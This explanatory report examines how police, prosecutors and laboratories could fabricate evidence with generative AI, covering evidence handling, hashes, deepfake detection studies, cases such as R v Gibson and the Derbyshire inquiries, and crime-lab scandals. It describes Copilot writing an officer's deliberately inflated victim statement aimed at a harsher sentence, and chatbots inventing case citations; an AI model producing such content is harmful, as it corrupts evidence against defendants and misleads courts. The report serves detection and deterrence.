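# Detecting and deterring state fabrication of evidence with generative AI

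## How police evidence is gathered, disclosed and tested

State fabrication of evidence occurs when a police officer, prosecutor, state laboratory or other public authority knowingly creates or alters evidence for use against a person. The practice predates computers. Officers have planted drugs and invented confessions, and laboratory analysts have reported results for tests they never ran. Generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio, video or data files in response to instructions) gives them another way to fabricate evidence.

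Three cases show the range of ways the state could fabricate evidence with AI. In the statement case, an officer has a chatbot write a witness's statement. In the recording case, an agency makes or alters a recording and files it as its own camera's. In the laboratory case, an analyst generates data for a test that nobody ran. Each of them would pass the result off as ordinary evidence. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) calls this "unacknowledged" AI evidence, meaning material that a party presents as authentic when AI made or altered it. Acknowledged AI evidence, such as an accident reconstruction that a party credits to software, is an easier problem because the court knows that AI was involved.

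Whether anyone catches such a fake depends on what steps the evidence goes through before a verdict and who holds it at each step. These steps are broadly the same in the United States and in England and Wales.

### From the scene to the verdict

Suppose someone robs a shop with a knife. Officers arrive with body-worn cameras running, seize a phone that the robber dropped, swab the knife for DNA and take a statement from the shopkeeper. The police now hold all this evidence, and for some time nobody outside the force will see it. An officer even writes the shopkeeper's statement. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that English practice lets an officer write the statement from the witness's account, provided that the witness reads it or hears it read, adopts it as true and signs it.

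The phone and the knife go to the force's evidence store, and the camera footage goes to a server that the force runs or rents. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises police to copy any useful video to the evidence unit quickly, before something overwrites it, and to wipe the cameras periodically because officers can lose them. The advice is sensible, but it means that the camera soon no longer holds the original footage to compare with the force's file.

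Next, in the laboratory, a digital examiner makes an "image" of the phone, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted text and other data a user never sees, and works from that copy. The image is often stored on a computer system outside the evidence unit, and the owner may get the phone back once the image is made. The DNA analyst uses up some of the swab. The instrument's data files stay on the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory usually sends out only a short report.

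A prosecutor then decides whether to charge, mostly by reading the officers' reports, the statements and the laboratory's conclusions, and perhaps by viewing a few clips. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service makes this decision in serious cases and the police make it in minor ones. The prosecutor works from copies, while the police and the laboratory keep the originals.

After charge, the prosecution must disclose its evidence to the defence. US federal rules let the defence inspect and copy the items and test results that the government plans to use, and the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to turn over evidence favourable to the accused. English law imposes a similar duty to disclose "unused" material that might undermine the prosecution or help the defence. The police list this material and a prosecutor decides what to release. The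 defence nearly always receives copies, such as a video file, a PDF of the laboratory report or, sometimes, a forensic image of a phone.

There are decent reasons for this. Once an original leaves the police, its custody record is no longer clean, and a defence team that damaged it would make it unusable for everyone. For digital items, Guttman and colleagues go further and treat a copy as identical to the original if codes computed from the two files match. In their view, the old legal preference for the "best evidence" then no longer applies. A defence lawyer can still ask for an expert to examine the original, but needs a reason to ask and someone to pay the expert. Some police camera systems also store video in a proprietary format that other people need special software to play.

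The defence is therefore outside the system that keeps the evidence. IJIS's *LEITTF Digital Evidence Whitepaper* (2024), written by a US task force, describes a "siloed redundant lifecycle" of law enforcement, prosecution and the courts, a list that omits the defence. The defence also does not appear as an employer in a 2021 survey of 1,443 American evidence handlers, of whom 742 worked for law enforcement, 389 for forensic laboratories and 71 for courts.

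Before or during the trial, the judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the jury may see the item. A witness, usually an officer or an analyst, testifies under oath about what the item is, the defence cross-examines the witness, and the jury decides how much to believe. Most defendants plead guilty before these steps, so most evidence is never tested this way.

### Three standards of proof

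For many items, the judge applies a very modest test, asking whether the evidence is "sufficient to support a finding", meaning that a reasonable jury could find the fact. The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Guy Huddleston had sold stolen videotapes and denied knowing that they were stolen. To show that he did know, prosecutors offered evidence that he had also sold stolen televisions. Their proof that the televisions were stolen was thin. He wanted $28 for each new set, had a large number to sell and could not produce a bill of sale. The Court held that the trial judge could admit the evidence without being convinced that the televisions were stolen, as long as jurors could reasonably have reached that conclusion from all the evidence, including his sales of other stolen goods from the same supplier.

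Under this test the judge does not weigh credibility. The Ninth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, said so when a defendant complained that the trial judge had never considered whether a witness to his alleged earlier abuse was believable. American courts use the same test for authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Kelly Griffith, a legal editor whom Runyon interviewed, considers the test a fairly low bar. An officer can normally meet it by testifying that the footage came from her camera.

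On other questions the judge must personally find that the fact is more likely than not true, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), a drug case, prosecutors wanted the jury to hear what an accomplice, Angelo Lonardo, had said outside court. Such statements were admissible against the defendant only if he and Lonardo were conspirators, which the defence disputed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove the conspiracy to the judge by a preponderance of the evidence.

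Proof beyond reasonable doubt is required for the verdict itself. English judges usually tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt, and the wording matters. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *QEBrief crime newsletter June 2026* (2026) describes a homicide trial in which the jury's written directions allowed a conviction if the defendants' acts "were not or may not have been defensive". The Court of Appeal quashed two manslaughter convictions because a juror who thought self-defence quite possible could still have convicted on those words.

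Jurors must be sure of guilt, though they need not be sure that every exhibit is genuine. A forged clip admitted under the lowest test can influence their verdict along with the other evidence, and they may never hear it challenged.

### Chain of custody, metadata and hash values

Three kinds of record help to show that nobody swapped or changed an item after it was collected. The oldest is the chain of custody. NIST's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), written by a committee of US police, laboratory and legal specialists, describes it as a chronological record of an item's transfer, handling and storage from collection to return or disposal, and warns that a break in it can make the item useless in court. For the dropped phone, the log might show that Officer Reed seized it at 21:40 on 3 March, that a clerk, Shah, sealed it in the store at 23:15, and that an examiner,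 Lund, signed it out on the morning of 5 March. If the phone came back on 9 March but Lund had signed only for the first day, the defence could ask who had it for the rest of that time.

Metadata is data about a file, such as when and on what device it was made. It can help establish time, location, sequence and source, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with evidence before the International Criminal Court. A photograph of the shop front on the phone, with a time stamp of 19:12 and the shop's coordinates, would suggest that the phone's owner had scouted the shop. But metadata is easy to lose or change. Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator, told Axios for *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* that in some cases he had only a forwarded email, without the original, whose metadata might have been crucial. Free software can also change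 a time stamp.

A hash value is a short code computed from the whole content of a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the two codes look unrelated even though the words are nearly the same. If Lund records the hash of the phone image on 5 March, and a defence expert gets the same hash from her copy in October, her copy is identical to the file Lund hashed.

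A matching hash does not show that the file was genuine when it was first hashed. Guttman and colleagues warn that someone could change the evidence before hashing it, change it afterwards and replace the stored hash with a new one, or exploit flaws in the older MD5 and SHA-1 methods to prepare two versions with the same hash. They recommend hashing evidence as close to collection as possible and storing the hashes where people with access to the evidence cannot alter them. These measures work well against an outsider or a dishonest clerk, but they do very little if the person who collects the item fabricated it, because a fake hashed on the first day will always match its own hash. Digital signatures that a camera adds at the moment of recording are an attempt to solve this problem.

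### What generative AI changes

Courts have long had to deal with forged documents and doctored photographs. The main change with AI is that a good forgery takes less skill, less time and fewer accomplices.

Generative AI changes written statements least, since officers could always write false ones, but a chatbot makes them more fluent and faster to write. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal in England decided in September 2026, a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most impactful victim statement possible. This was enough to put a document before a sentencing judge. According to Dolan and Hill, the judge recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in interview. A more restrained prompt might well have produced a statement that escaped notice. AI prose in a police file is also no longer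 suspicious in itself. According to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, software can already turn body-camera recordings into draft reports, in which officers fill in some blanks before submitting them.

Fake recordings have become much cheaper to make. Staging a video used to take actors, a location and several people who would keep the secret, and altering one convincingly took a skilled editor. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a test set of AI-made clips of people speaking, contains five-second videos generated from a written description or from a single frame of real footage. The fastest of the freely available models used took about three minutes per clip on one data-centre graphics processor, and the others took 12 and 33. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes, little better than guessing.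 When the fastest model started from a real frame, they recognised only 25.2% of the fakes and called genuine videos fake almost as often (24.0%), so they could barely tell the two apart.

A police force with a large archive of body-camera footage has many starting frames for generating fake video. However, the clips in this test were short, silent and showed one person, and a long struggle with several people shouting would be harder to fake. Sound alone is probably not the obstacle, since Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Axios in July 2025 that AI tools had already perfected fake images and audio.

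Jurors may also struggle to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had one AI model describe 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes (dented cars, receipts, spoiled food), and had six others make new pictures from the descriptions, without selecting the best results. The 136 lay people who judged the real and generated pictures, a fair stand-in for jurors, were right 64.8% of the time. They were right on 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest generators. The slowest fifth of answers were less accurate than the fastest fifth. Participants saw small images and could not zoom in, so a juror with a large print might do somewhat better. Participants also judged 35.8% of the genuine photographs to be fake, which could help a guilty defendant who falsely claims that a real photograph was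 fabricated.

A laboratory analyst could always type a false result into a report, but it was harder to fake the raw data behind it, which a colleague or defence expert might ask to see. Generative AI has made that easy too. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 PhD-level reviewers averaged 50.5% accuracy when distinguishing authentic laboratory images from AI forgeries that could reverse a study's conclusion. According to *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, researchers used commercial tools to produce convincing fake microscope images in under an hour, and experts among 250 scientists were right 40–51% of the time. The paper also reports that Google's Gemini, when prompted, took only minutes to write reusable code for manipulating diffraction data.

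*Scientific slop*, an article on fraud in genomics, says that fake research images "no longer require a skilled forger. They require a prompt." The general point seems right, although crime laboratories mostly produce DNA profiles and drug traces, and a forger would have to reproduce the formats of their instrument files. Checking such images remains slow and often takes the raw files, the instruments or the biological samples, all of which the state usually holds in a criminal case.

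AI can fake a body-camera clip more easily than it can fake the records the clip has to match, such as the dispatch log, the upload record and footage from other officers' cameras. An officer working alone could make a false clip in an afternoon, but a colleague's footage could still contradict it. A unit whose members cover for one another controls much more of the record, so the number of accomplices probably now matters more than anyone's skill.

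Maura Grossman, a research professor whom Runyon interviewed, suggests that judges ask whether an item is too good to be true, whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is complicated or implausible. Those are good questions to put to a private litigant, but a police force could answer them plausibly even if it had fabricated the item. It could say that it routinely wipes its cameras, that it returned the phone to its owner, and that its own log and hash show the copy is sound. Nearly every check between the scene and the verdict relies on the honesty of the people who gathered the evidence, so these checks may fail when those people fabricated it.

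## What counts as state fabrication, and the cases known so far

An item counts as state fabrication if it is false, a public authority made or altered it, the people responsible did so knowingly, and they meant it to be used against a person. These conditions exclude the good deal of false material that generative AI puts into police and court files by accident, because punishing dishonest officers would do little about it. Most of the incidents reported so far meet only some of them.

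### Testing the four conditions

The authority condition excludes private people, even those who help the prosecution. *AI as witness coach*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, discusses *R v FGD*, a 2026 decision of the Court of Appeal in England. A prosecution witness had fed material into an AI tool, which produced a summary of the witness's recollection, a list of likely cross-examination questions and suggested answers. Defence counsel asked the court to halt the case, arguing that cross-examination would not be enough. The Court of Appeal agreed that the witness's use of the tool was impermissible coaching. The harm to the defence may have been as great as any an officer could cause, but the witness acted as a private person. If an officer had supplied the material and suggested the tool, the same testimony would have come much closer to state fabrication.

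The knowledge condition separates fabrication from a chatbot's unnoticed error. In early 2026 the chief of West Midlands Police had to apologise over his force's advice about a football match in Birmingham. According to Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026), the advice mentioned an earlier match, invented by an AI, between Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, and West Ham United. A local safety group relied on the advice when it barred Maccabi's fans. A public authority put forward something false that counted against identifiable people, but nobody has shown that the officers knew it was false.

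An error of this kind can go uncorrected for months. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a boy who is now 14 challenged a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to prosecute him for something he allegedly did at 11. A senior prosecutor reviewed the case on 21 April 2026 and decided to continue, and her written record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later without correcting the mistake. The CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers only on 7 October, and they found the false citation. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not change the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI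 answer to an internet search. A legal citation is not evidence, and the prosecutor may well have believed the case was real.

People notice absurd errors sooner than plausible ones. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes an AI-drafted report in Utah that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background. Someone caught this before the report was submitted, but would probably have missed a wrong jacket colour.

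An officer who signs an AI draft without reading it is harder to classify. He knows that he has not checked the draft, but not that it is false. This seems closer to serious carelessness than to fabrication, and a force might still reasonably dismiss him for it. But an officer who knew the draft was false can also claim that he did not read it and blame the chatbot. What he typed into the chatbot is then often the best evidence of what he knew.

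Whether an item is false depends on what its maker presents it as. Suppose a street camera recorded the shop robber's getaway car, but the number plate is a smear eight pixels high. Ordinary enlargement software calculates each new pixel from its neighbours, which makes the plate bigger without adding detail. A generative tool adds detail based on what it learned from other pictures, and may turn a blurred 3 into a crisp 8. An officer who hands over both versions and explains what the software did has fabricated nothing, whether or not a judge lets the jury see the enhanced one. An officer who files only the sharp version as the camera's own footage, knowing that the software invents detail, has fabricated evidence, even if the plate turns out to be correct. If he believes the software only cleans the picture, the item is just as misleading, but he doesn't know that the detail is invented.

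A true account rewritten for effect is the hardest case, because every fact in it may be right. Dolan and Hill set out the limits for an officer who writes a witness's statement or a lawyer who tidies one up. The witness must sign the statement, and it must accurately reflect her own uninfluenced evidence, keep to facts, and avoid argument and unauthorised opinion. Correcting the grammar is within those limits, but an officer who adds terror that the witness never expressed has produced a false record of what she said, even if she probably was terrified.

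People who draft witness statements crossed this line long before chatbots. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris*, a 2013 civil case, Mr Justice Briggs criticised statements that were really advocacy and held that the offending parts should be removed. A lawyer's overwritten statement in a commercial dispute is an abuse of the court's process. When a police officer knowingly does the same to get someone convicted or to lengthen a sentence, it meets all four conditions.

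The last condition, use against a person, also covers uses outside a trial, such as a document that persuades a prosecutor to charge someone or a judge to impose a longer sentence. It excludes a fake picture on a recruitment poster, which may mislead the public but is not used to accuse anyone.

### Acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence

Whether AI evidence is acknowledged or unacknowledged depends on what a party tells the court about it, so the same file can be either. A generated clip of a robbery is acknowledged if the prosecutor calls it an illustration, but unacknowledged if an officer says it came from her camera. State fabrication with AI will nearly always be unacknowledged, because a fabricator who admitted using AI would lose most of the benefit.

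An Arizona sentencing showed that acknowledging the use of AI does not solve every problem. A man shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a confrontation at a traffic light in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video that combined real recordings of him with an AI likeness, which spoke words of forgiveness to the killer. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that this was believed to be a first in American courts. Everyone in the room knew the likeness was made with AI, but the judge praised the video, called it genuine, treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years.

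The Arizona Court of Appeals set aside the sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* on 30 September 2026 but left the conviction standing. Brown (2026) reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court accepted the genuine footage but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented what Pelkey's sister had imagined as if it came directly from him. Telling the judge that the video was artificial did not fix this. Because the defendant had not objected at the hearing, he had to meet the demanding test of "fundamental error", and he still won a new sentencing.

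The family was a private party and hid nothing, so this was not state fabrication. But a court can know how a video was made and still attribute its words to the wrong person.

### R v Gibson

The clearest known case of a police officer using a chatbot to shape evidence is *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal in England decided on 22 September 2026. Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and received a 44-month sentence. The prosecution had given the sentencing judge a victim personal statement, which is a victim's account of how a crime has affected her. Gibson sought permission to appeal partly on the ground that an officer had used AI to prepare the statement.

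The officer asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the victim's interview into an impactful statement. In the further instructions that Dolan and Hill quote, the officer told it to focus on the knife offence while also covering the abuse as a whole, and to write the statement so that it "meets the higher harm category for sentencing". English sentencing guidelines sort offences partly by the harm they caused, and a higher category generally means a longer sentence. The officer pasted in wording from the guideline and told Copilot to aim for the longest sentence available, with a statement so "tear-jerking" that a judge would cry.

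These instructions are about as strong as any document could be as evidence of the officer's knowledge. The officer chose the legal category first and then asked for a statement to fit it.

The appeal failed on this ground because the sentencing judge had discounted the rhetoric and taken from the statement only that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that both details came from the victim's interview, not from Copilot. It concluded that the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

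This reasoning seems right on the facts, but it depended on luck. The judge was sceptical of the prose, and there was an interview transcript to compare with the statement. If the officer had taken a short account over the telephone and kept no recording, nobody could have worked out which fears came from the victim and which from Copilot. *Horcasitas*, decided eight days later, had the opposite result largely because the Arizona judge had relied on the AI's words.

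The Court of Appeal criticised the officer's method much more harshly than the result might suggest. It called the use of AI "deplorable" and said that the police must never produce witness statements this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. Dolan and Hill read this, probably rightly, as criticism of the officer for corrupting the evidence, not of the use of AI in itself. Giving the same instructions to a talented colleague would have been just as wrong, though the colleague might have refused or told someone.

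The court could quote the instructions, so somebody must have obtained the Copilot conversation or a record of it. Dolan and Hill do not explain who found it, or when. They report that the officer was no longer on frontline duties and was under investigation over this and other cases, so an internal inquiry is one plausible source. The record matters a great deal for detection because the statement's style might have raised suspicion but could not alone have shown that the officer was aiming for a particular sentencing category.

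*Gibson* meets all four conditions. The officer knew what they were doing, the prosecution used the statement against Gibson, and the document falsely presented Copilot's rhetoric as a victim's description of her own suffering. It is a mild example because the facts that affected the sentence were genuine. A harder case for the courts would be a sober statement with one invented detail, such as a threat that nobody made.

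### The Derbyshire investigation

Three months before *Gibson*, Derbyshire Constabulary, a force in the English Midlands, announced a criminal investigation into one of its officers. The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, which in English law requires intent. The investigation concerns the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases", in the force's words. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported on 15 June that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties, had not named them or given their role, and had made no arrests.

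Unnamed sources made more detailed allegations. Irish Legal News' *England* describes the officer as a detective who had worked on several rape investigations as well as other crimes. The sources allege that the detective used an AI chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and asked it to maximise the impact of the statements and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said the detective used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes that he or she believed were justified.

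These allegations are unproven. The detective had not been charged when Irish Legal News reported them. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) still described a criminal investigation on 25 August, as did *Derbyshire police officer investigated over alleged AI-generated evidence in England* (2026), from the minor outlet Cedar News, on 22 October. Irish Legal News describes the detective as suspended, while the earlier report mentions only removal from frontline duties.

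The CPS is reviewing some rape convictions, but has not disclosed how many, and has contacted defence lawyers and the courts. Rape trials often depend on whether the jury believes the complainant, so the wording of her statement can matter more than in a case with good physical evidence. A review could also harm victims who told the truth, because an officer's embellishment gives the defence a reason to doubt the whole account. Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, a national unit that oversees police use of AI, has told forces to pause some uses, including preparing court statements.

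If the allegations are true, the statements would probably meet the definition for the same reasons as in *Gibson*. It is less clear whether the case summaries would. A summary is an officer's description of the evidence, and prosecutors expect some advocacy in it. It becomes fabrication only if it reports evidence that does not exist or if the officer knowingly misstates what a witness said. The published allegations concern emphasis and persuasion, and it is unclear from them whether the chatbot invented any facts.

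A second investigation also involves Derbyshire police. In October, TechSpot reported that the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, was investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. The force referred the matter on 23 June and the inquiry began in August. The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that officers kept operational and personal data out of it. The IOPC has made no finding.

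TechSpot does not connect this detective with the June case. A short online summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, describes a detective chief inspector and treats the June case as involving another officer, which is weak evidence that there are two people. The alleged conduct is different in any case. A senior detective's decision log exists partly so that others can later check whether the investigation was fair. If a chatbot composed the reasons in it, the log would be a poor guide to what the detective thought. It would be a false record of the investigation, but it would be evidence against a suspect only if the prosecution used it that way.

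The officer in *Gibson* may or may not be one of the Derbyshire detectives. All the officers have come under investigation over AI, and Copilot appears in both *Gibson* and the IOPC inquiry. However, Dolan and Hill do not name the force in *Gibson*, and none of the reports on Derbyshire mentions Jerome Gibson.

### Westbrook and Bhima Koregaon

Two further incidents are borderline for opposite reasons. In Westbrook, AI altered a police picture, but nobody seems to have meant any harm. In the Bhima Koregaon case, somebody very probably planted evidence to put people in prison, but they did not use generative AI, and no court has found who did it.

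In the summer of 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of seized drugs on Facebook. Readers noticed garbled lettering on the packaging and accused the department of using AI. The department denied it, and then had to apologise. An officer had used an AI-equipped app to add the department's patch to a real photograph, and the app had also redrawn parts of the picture. The department let reporters see the actual drugs.

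The department accepted responsibility. There is no sign that the officer meant to change the evidence, and the picture was publicity, not a court exhibit, so the case meets neither the knowledge condition nor the use condition. The department's initial denial is more worrying than the picture. It vouched for the altered image in good faith, although it held the drugs and could have compared them with the post, and it might have done the same if a defence lawyer had asked. An altered picture of a genuine seizure also helps a guilty defendant claim that police faked the rest of the evidence.

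The Bhima Koregaon case takes its name from an Indian village where violence broke out on 1 January 2018. The authorities later arrested sixteen activists, lawyers and academics, accusing them of links to a banned Maoist group. Much of the case rested on letters that police found on the defendants' computers, including one that appeared to discuss assassinating the prime minister. One defendant, the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, died in custody in July 2021, aged 84.

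Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm working for the defence, examined copies of the computers and reported in 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop of the activist Rona Wilson for 22 months. The intruder had used NetWire, a commercial remote-access program, and had placed the incriminating letters in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had ever opened the letters on that laptop, and their author had used a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one installed there. The firm also reported that the intruder began removing traces from Swamy's computer the day before police seized it.

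The evidence that someone planted the files is strong, although it comes from a defence expert. India's National Investigation Agency has rejected it and has said that an accredited laboratory found no malware. The evidence about who planted them is weaker. In 2022 the security company SentinelOne linked the intrusions to a long-running hacking campaign whose aims matched those of the Indian state. Later that year Wired reported that the hackers had added recovery details to several victims' email accounts, and that these were linked to a Pune police official closely involved in the case. This is a serious lead, and it would satisfy the authority condition if a court accepted it. When the Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025, no court had ruled on whether the files were planted.

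Someone outside the state exposed this intrusion through a detailed study of the traces on the computer. The usual records of police evidence could not have exposed it, because police seized a real laptop from its real owner with the planted letters already on it, so the custody log and hash could both have been correct. One clue was the version of Word used to write the letters. Generative AI would not have removed that clue, but a model given a victim's stolen emails could now write letters in his style, and a reader who knew him well might no longer be able to object that he did not write like that.

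### The three test cases

The shop robbery illustrates each of the three test cases. In the statement case, the shopkeeper tells Officer Reed that the robber had a knife and a dark jacket. Reed has a chatbot turn this into a far more frightening statement that also mentions a scar, because the suspect has one. The shopkeeper signs it without reading it closely, and Reed files it as her words.

In the recording case, someone in the force takes a frame of genuine body-camera footage and uses a video model to generate four seconds in which the suspect raises the knife. The clip goes onto the force's server under the camera's name, with a hash and a log entry. In the laboratory case, the analyst never tests the swab from the knife. She uses software to produce a data file that looks like the instrument's output and shows the suspect's DNA profile, then writes her usual short report.

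The statement case has happened, at least in a milder form. *Gibson* involved a chatbot, an officer with the same purpose and use in court, but no invented fact like the scar. The Derbyshire allegations describe something similar on a larger scale. No court or inquiry appears to have found that a police force made a recording with generative AI and filed it as its own camera's. Westbrook shows only that an officer can alter an image with AI by accident, and Bhima Koregaon only that someone was willing to forge digital evidence for a prosecution. There also appears to be no proven laboratory case involving AI, although analysts have invented results without it for decades.

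The short list of known cases is a poor guide to how many there are. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use in published judgments from England and Wales. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, summarizes the findings. Most of its examples are invented precedents or statutes, and its only police statement matches *Gibson*. But most criminal sentencings never produce a published judgment, and *Gibson* became visible only because the defendant appealed.

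Police forces' own figures are little help in estimating how often this happens. In response to a freedom of information request, Dorset Police said it had brought no disciplinary proceedings over misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026. Its officers may have behaved well, or nobody may have checked. Derbyshire would presumably have given a similar answer before its internal review of a detective's Copilot use.

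Statements probably came to light first because they are the easiest of the three to fake and to catch. Officers write them every week, and a chatbot on a work computer may keep a record of the instructions. The IOPC plans to examine more than a year of the Derbyshire detective's Copilot use, so some record of it presumably exists. An officer who used a private account on a personal phone would leave the force much less evidence. Someone who forged a recording or a laboratory file would also have more reason to hide the work from the start, since no employer would mistake it for help with paperwork.

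## What crime laboratory scandals and the Post Office case showed

The closest precedents for the laboratory case are scandals in which analysts falsified results by hand. Courts and investigators have reconstructed four American scandals in detail: those of Fred Zain in West Virginia, Annie Dookhan and Sonja Farak in Massachusetts, and Yvonne "Missy" Woods in Colorado. The Post Office scandal in Britain differed in that prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software, helped by a presumption in English law that computers work properly.

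### What the four analysts did

Zain, a state trooper, ran the serology section of the West Virginia State Police laboratory from about 1979 to 1989. Before DNA testing, serologists compared blood groups and enzymes in blood and other body fluids from a crime scene with those of a suspect. In *Investigation of the West Virginia State Police Crime Laboratory, Serology Division* (1993), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia adopted the findings of James Holliday, a retired judge who had brought in two outside laboratory experts. The experts described eleven kinds of misconduct, including altering laboratory records and claiming to have tested several items after testing only one. In the case of Robert Parsons, four runs of an enzyme test on a bloodstained towel excluded him and a single blood-group test pointed to him, but Zain reported only the blood-group result.

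Dookhan tested suspected drugs at the state's Hinton laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. According to Midpage's digest of the main court decision, *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she admitted "dry-labbing" (reporting results for tests she had not run), contaminating samples and falsifying logs and quality checks. She often identified a powder just by looking at it. When a colleague's instrument did not confirm her guess, she sometimes added a known drug to the sample so that it would pass the next time.

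Farak worked as a chemist at the state's smaller laboratory in Amherst from 2004 to January 2013 and was addicted to drugs for most of that time. She took drugs first from the laboratory's reference supplies and later from police samples, and she often worked while intoxicated. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted her admission that she began tampering with other chemists' samples in the summer of 2012. She does not seem to have wanted anyone convicted, but she knew that prosecutors would use her certificates.

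Woods worked for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, a state police agency, for 29 years. Before an analyst produces a DNA profile, an instrument measures how much human and male DNA each sample contains. A "reagent blank", a tube holding only the chemicals, goes through the process alongside the samples. DNA in the blank may mean contamination, so the analyst has to stop and find the cause. In *Report of Investigation*, the bureau's internal affairs inquiry, Hassenstab (2024) found that Woods had deleted or changed figures in the spreadsheets exported from the instrument. In the early count, 153 cases had deleted values for blanks, and she may also have tampered with those blanks. In eight more cases, she deleted the male reading for items from a female victim and wrongly reported that no male DNA was present.

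The bureau said in 2024 that it had found no sign of Woods inventing a DNA match, so she was mostly hiding problems to save time. That is still serious, because male DNA removed from a sexual assault file could have belonged to someone other than the accused.

| | Zain | Dookhan | Farak | Woods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About 1979–1989 | 2003–2012 | 2004–2013 | Irregularities from 2008 to 2023 |
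| Misconduct | Overstated, altered and invented blood-marker results | Reported untested drugs, contaminated samples, forged logs | Took drugs from supplies and samples, worked while intoxicated | Deleted and changed DNA measurements, skipped checks |
| Warnings | Complaints by 1985 | Colleagues' doubts about her speed; 90 samples taken without authority in June 2011 | Few before 2013 | Colleagues' reports in 2014 and 2018 |
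| Who exposed it | A convicted man, through a DNA test | Colleagues, then the State Police | A colleague; a defence lawyer later exposed its extent | An intern |
| Cases affected | 133 identifications in 1986–1989 records; total unknown | More than 20,000 defendants | Roughly 16,000 cases | 1,003 cases |
| Penalty | No conviction; died in 2002 awaiting a retrial | Three to five years in prison | 18 months in jail | Ten years in prison |
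| Relief | Hearings that disregarded his evidence | More than 21,000 cases dismissed | Mass dismissal | One murder conviction overturned; other challenges pending |

### How the misconduct came to light

Zain's downfall began with DNA testing in the case of Glen Dale Woodall. In 1987 Zain testified that Woodall's blood types were identical to a rapist's and that only 6 in 10,000 men in West Virginia would share the combination. The jury convicted Woodall, and the judge sentenced him to 203 to 335 years. DNA testing later proved that he could not have been the attacker, and the trial court overturned his conviction in 1992. Woodall sued the state, whose insurer reviewed Zain's work and recommended paying the policy limit of $1 million.

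Two of Zain's subordinates, Lynn Moreland and Gayle Midkiff, had seen the problem years earlier. They testified that he recorded results from test plates that looked blank to them, and Midkiff estimated that she had seen him do it at least 100 times. Both said they had complained to his superiors in writing. The superiors denied this, and nobody could find the letter. However, some complaint had evidently reached one superior, because he wrote to the FBI in March 1985 to ask about Zain's training and mentioned allegations of "misconduct and incompetence" against a member of the serology section. The inquiry that followed concentrated on Midkiff's emotional state. Another superior, who had no training in serology, said the women might as well have shown him "a page of Chinese arithmetic" as the blank plates.

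After the settlement with Woodall, two State Police officers audited Zain's files, found improprieties, and still reported "no material inclusion or exclusion errors". The head of the agency told the county prosecutor that no further action was needed, and it was his successor who asked the prosecutor to investigate. Zain had meanwhile moved to a laboratory in Texas, where he kept examining West Virginia evidence because some prosecutors preferred his results. In one murder case, his former colleague could find no blood on the suspect's jacket, but Zain found a stain consistent with the victim's blood.

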